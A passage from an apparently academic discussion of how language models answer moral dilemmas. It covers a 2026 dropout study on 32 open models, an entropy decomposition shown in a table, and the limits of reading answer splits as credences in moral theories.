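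Most models chose the obvious answer when there was one and otherwise divided their answers. A few large commercial models had clear and similar preferences even in the ambiguous cases. Shi and Scherrer suggest that training on human preferences may be the reason. The models in the survey are now old, but the method still applies to newer ones.

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tested 32 open models on versions of the Moral Machine dilemmas. They read the probabilities that each model gave to answering "1" or "2", instead of sampling its answers many times. They then calculated the entropy, which is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely:

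$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Confidence varied more between models than between moral questions. People strongly prefer to save more lives but have a much weaker preference between action and inaction, whereas most models were about equally confident on both questions.

Kwon and colleagues then used dropout to make the models less predictable, randomly switching off 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which control how much each part of a text influences the rest. With 10% switched off, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences, seven moved further away and one did not change. The researchers conclude that making models less overconfident can bring them closer to human judgment.

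Their measurements also allow a different explanation. They divided uncertainty into two parts. Conditional entropy is a model's average uncertainty about each dilemma. Mutual information is how much its answer depends on which dilemma it faces. Together they make up the total entropy, which is the entropy of the model's average answer. Three imaginary models show how these can differ:

| Probability of answering "1" | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
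|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every dilemma | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 in half the dilemmas, 0.1 in the other half | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 in every dilemma | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Dropout raised total entropy and mutual information but left conditional entropy almost unchanged. Moving from the last row of the table to the middle row would have the same effect, because the predictions would stay equally confident but would depend on the dilemma instead of always favouring the label "1". If the order of the outcomes was random, dropout may have helped partly by weakening a preference for one label, without making predictions about individual dilemmas less confident.

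Kwon and colleagues warn that a better score doesn't guarantee better agreement with people. Dropout moved some models further from human preferences on particular questions, including those about age and species. They suggest that models should ideally learn moral uncertainty from their training data instead of having it added afterwards, and they leave open whether machines should imitate human judgments.

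Even if a model split its answers 60/40 in every wording of a question, that would not mean it had a credence of 0.6 in a moral theory. The probabilities are over acts, and several theories may recommend the same act. They also depend on settings such as the sampling temperature, which works like the noise parameter in the softmax rule and can turn the same preferences into a 60/40 or a 90/10 split. And a model trained to imitate human writing may give an answer 60% of the time because 60% of writers would give it, so the split could reflect disagreement among writers rather than uncertainty in the model.

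To show that a model has a credence in a moral theory, researchers would have to link its answers to different questions. They could present an argument for the impartial theory and check whether the model's answers shift in all the dilemmas where that theory disagrees with its rivals, but not where they agree. They could also check whether its stated confidence in a theory predicts these answers, and whether it asks for moral advice more often when the advice could change its choice. A model that passed these tests would be acting as if it had credences, but researchers still could not separate those credences from its value scales using its choices alone.
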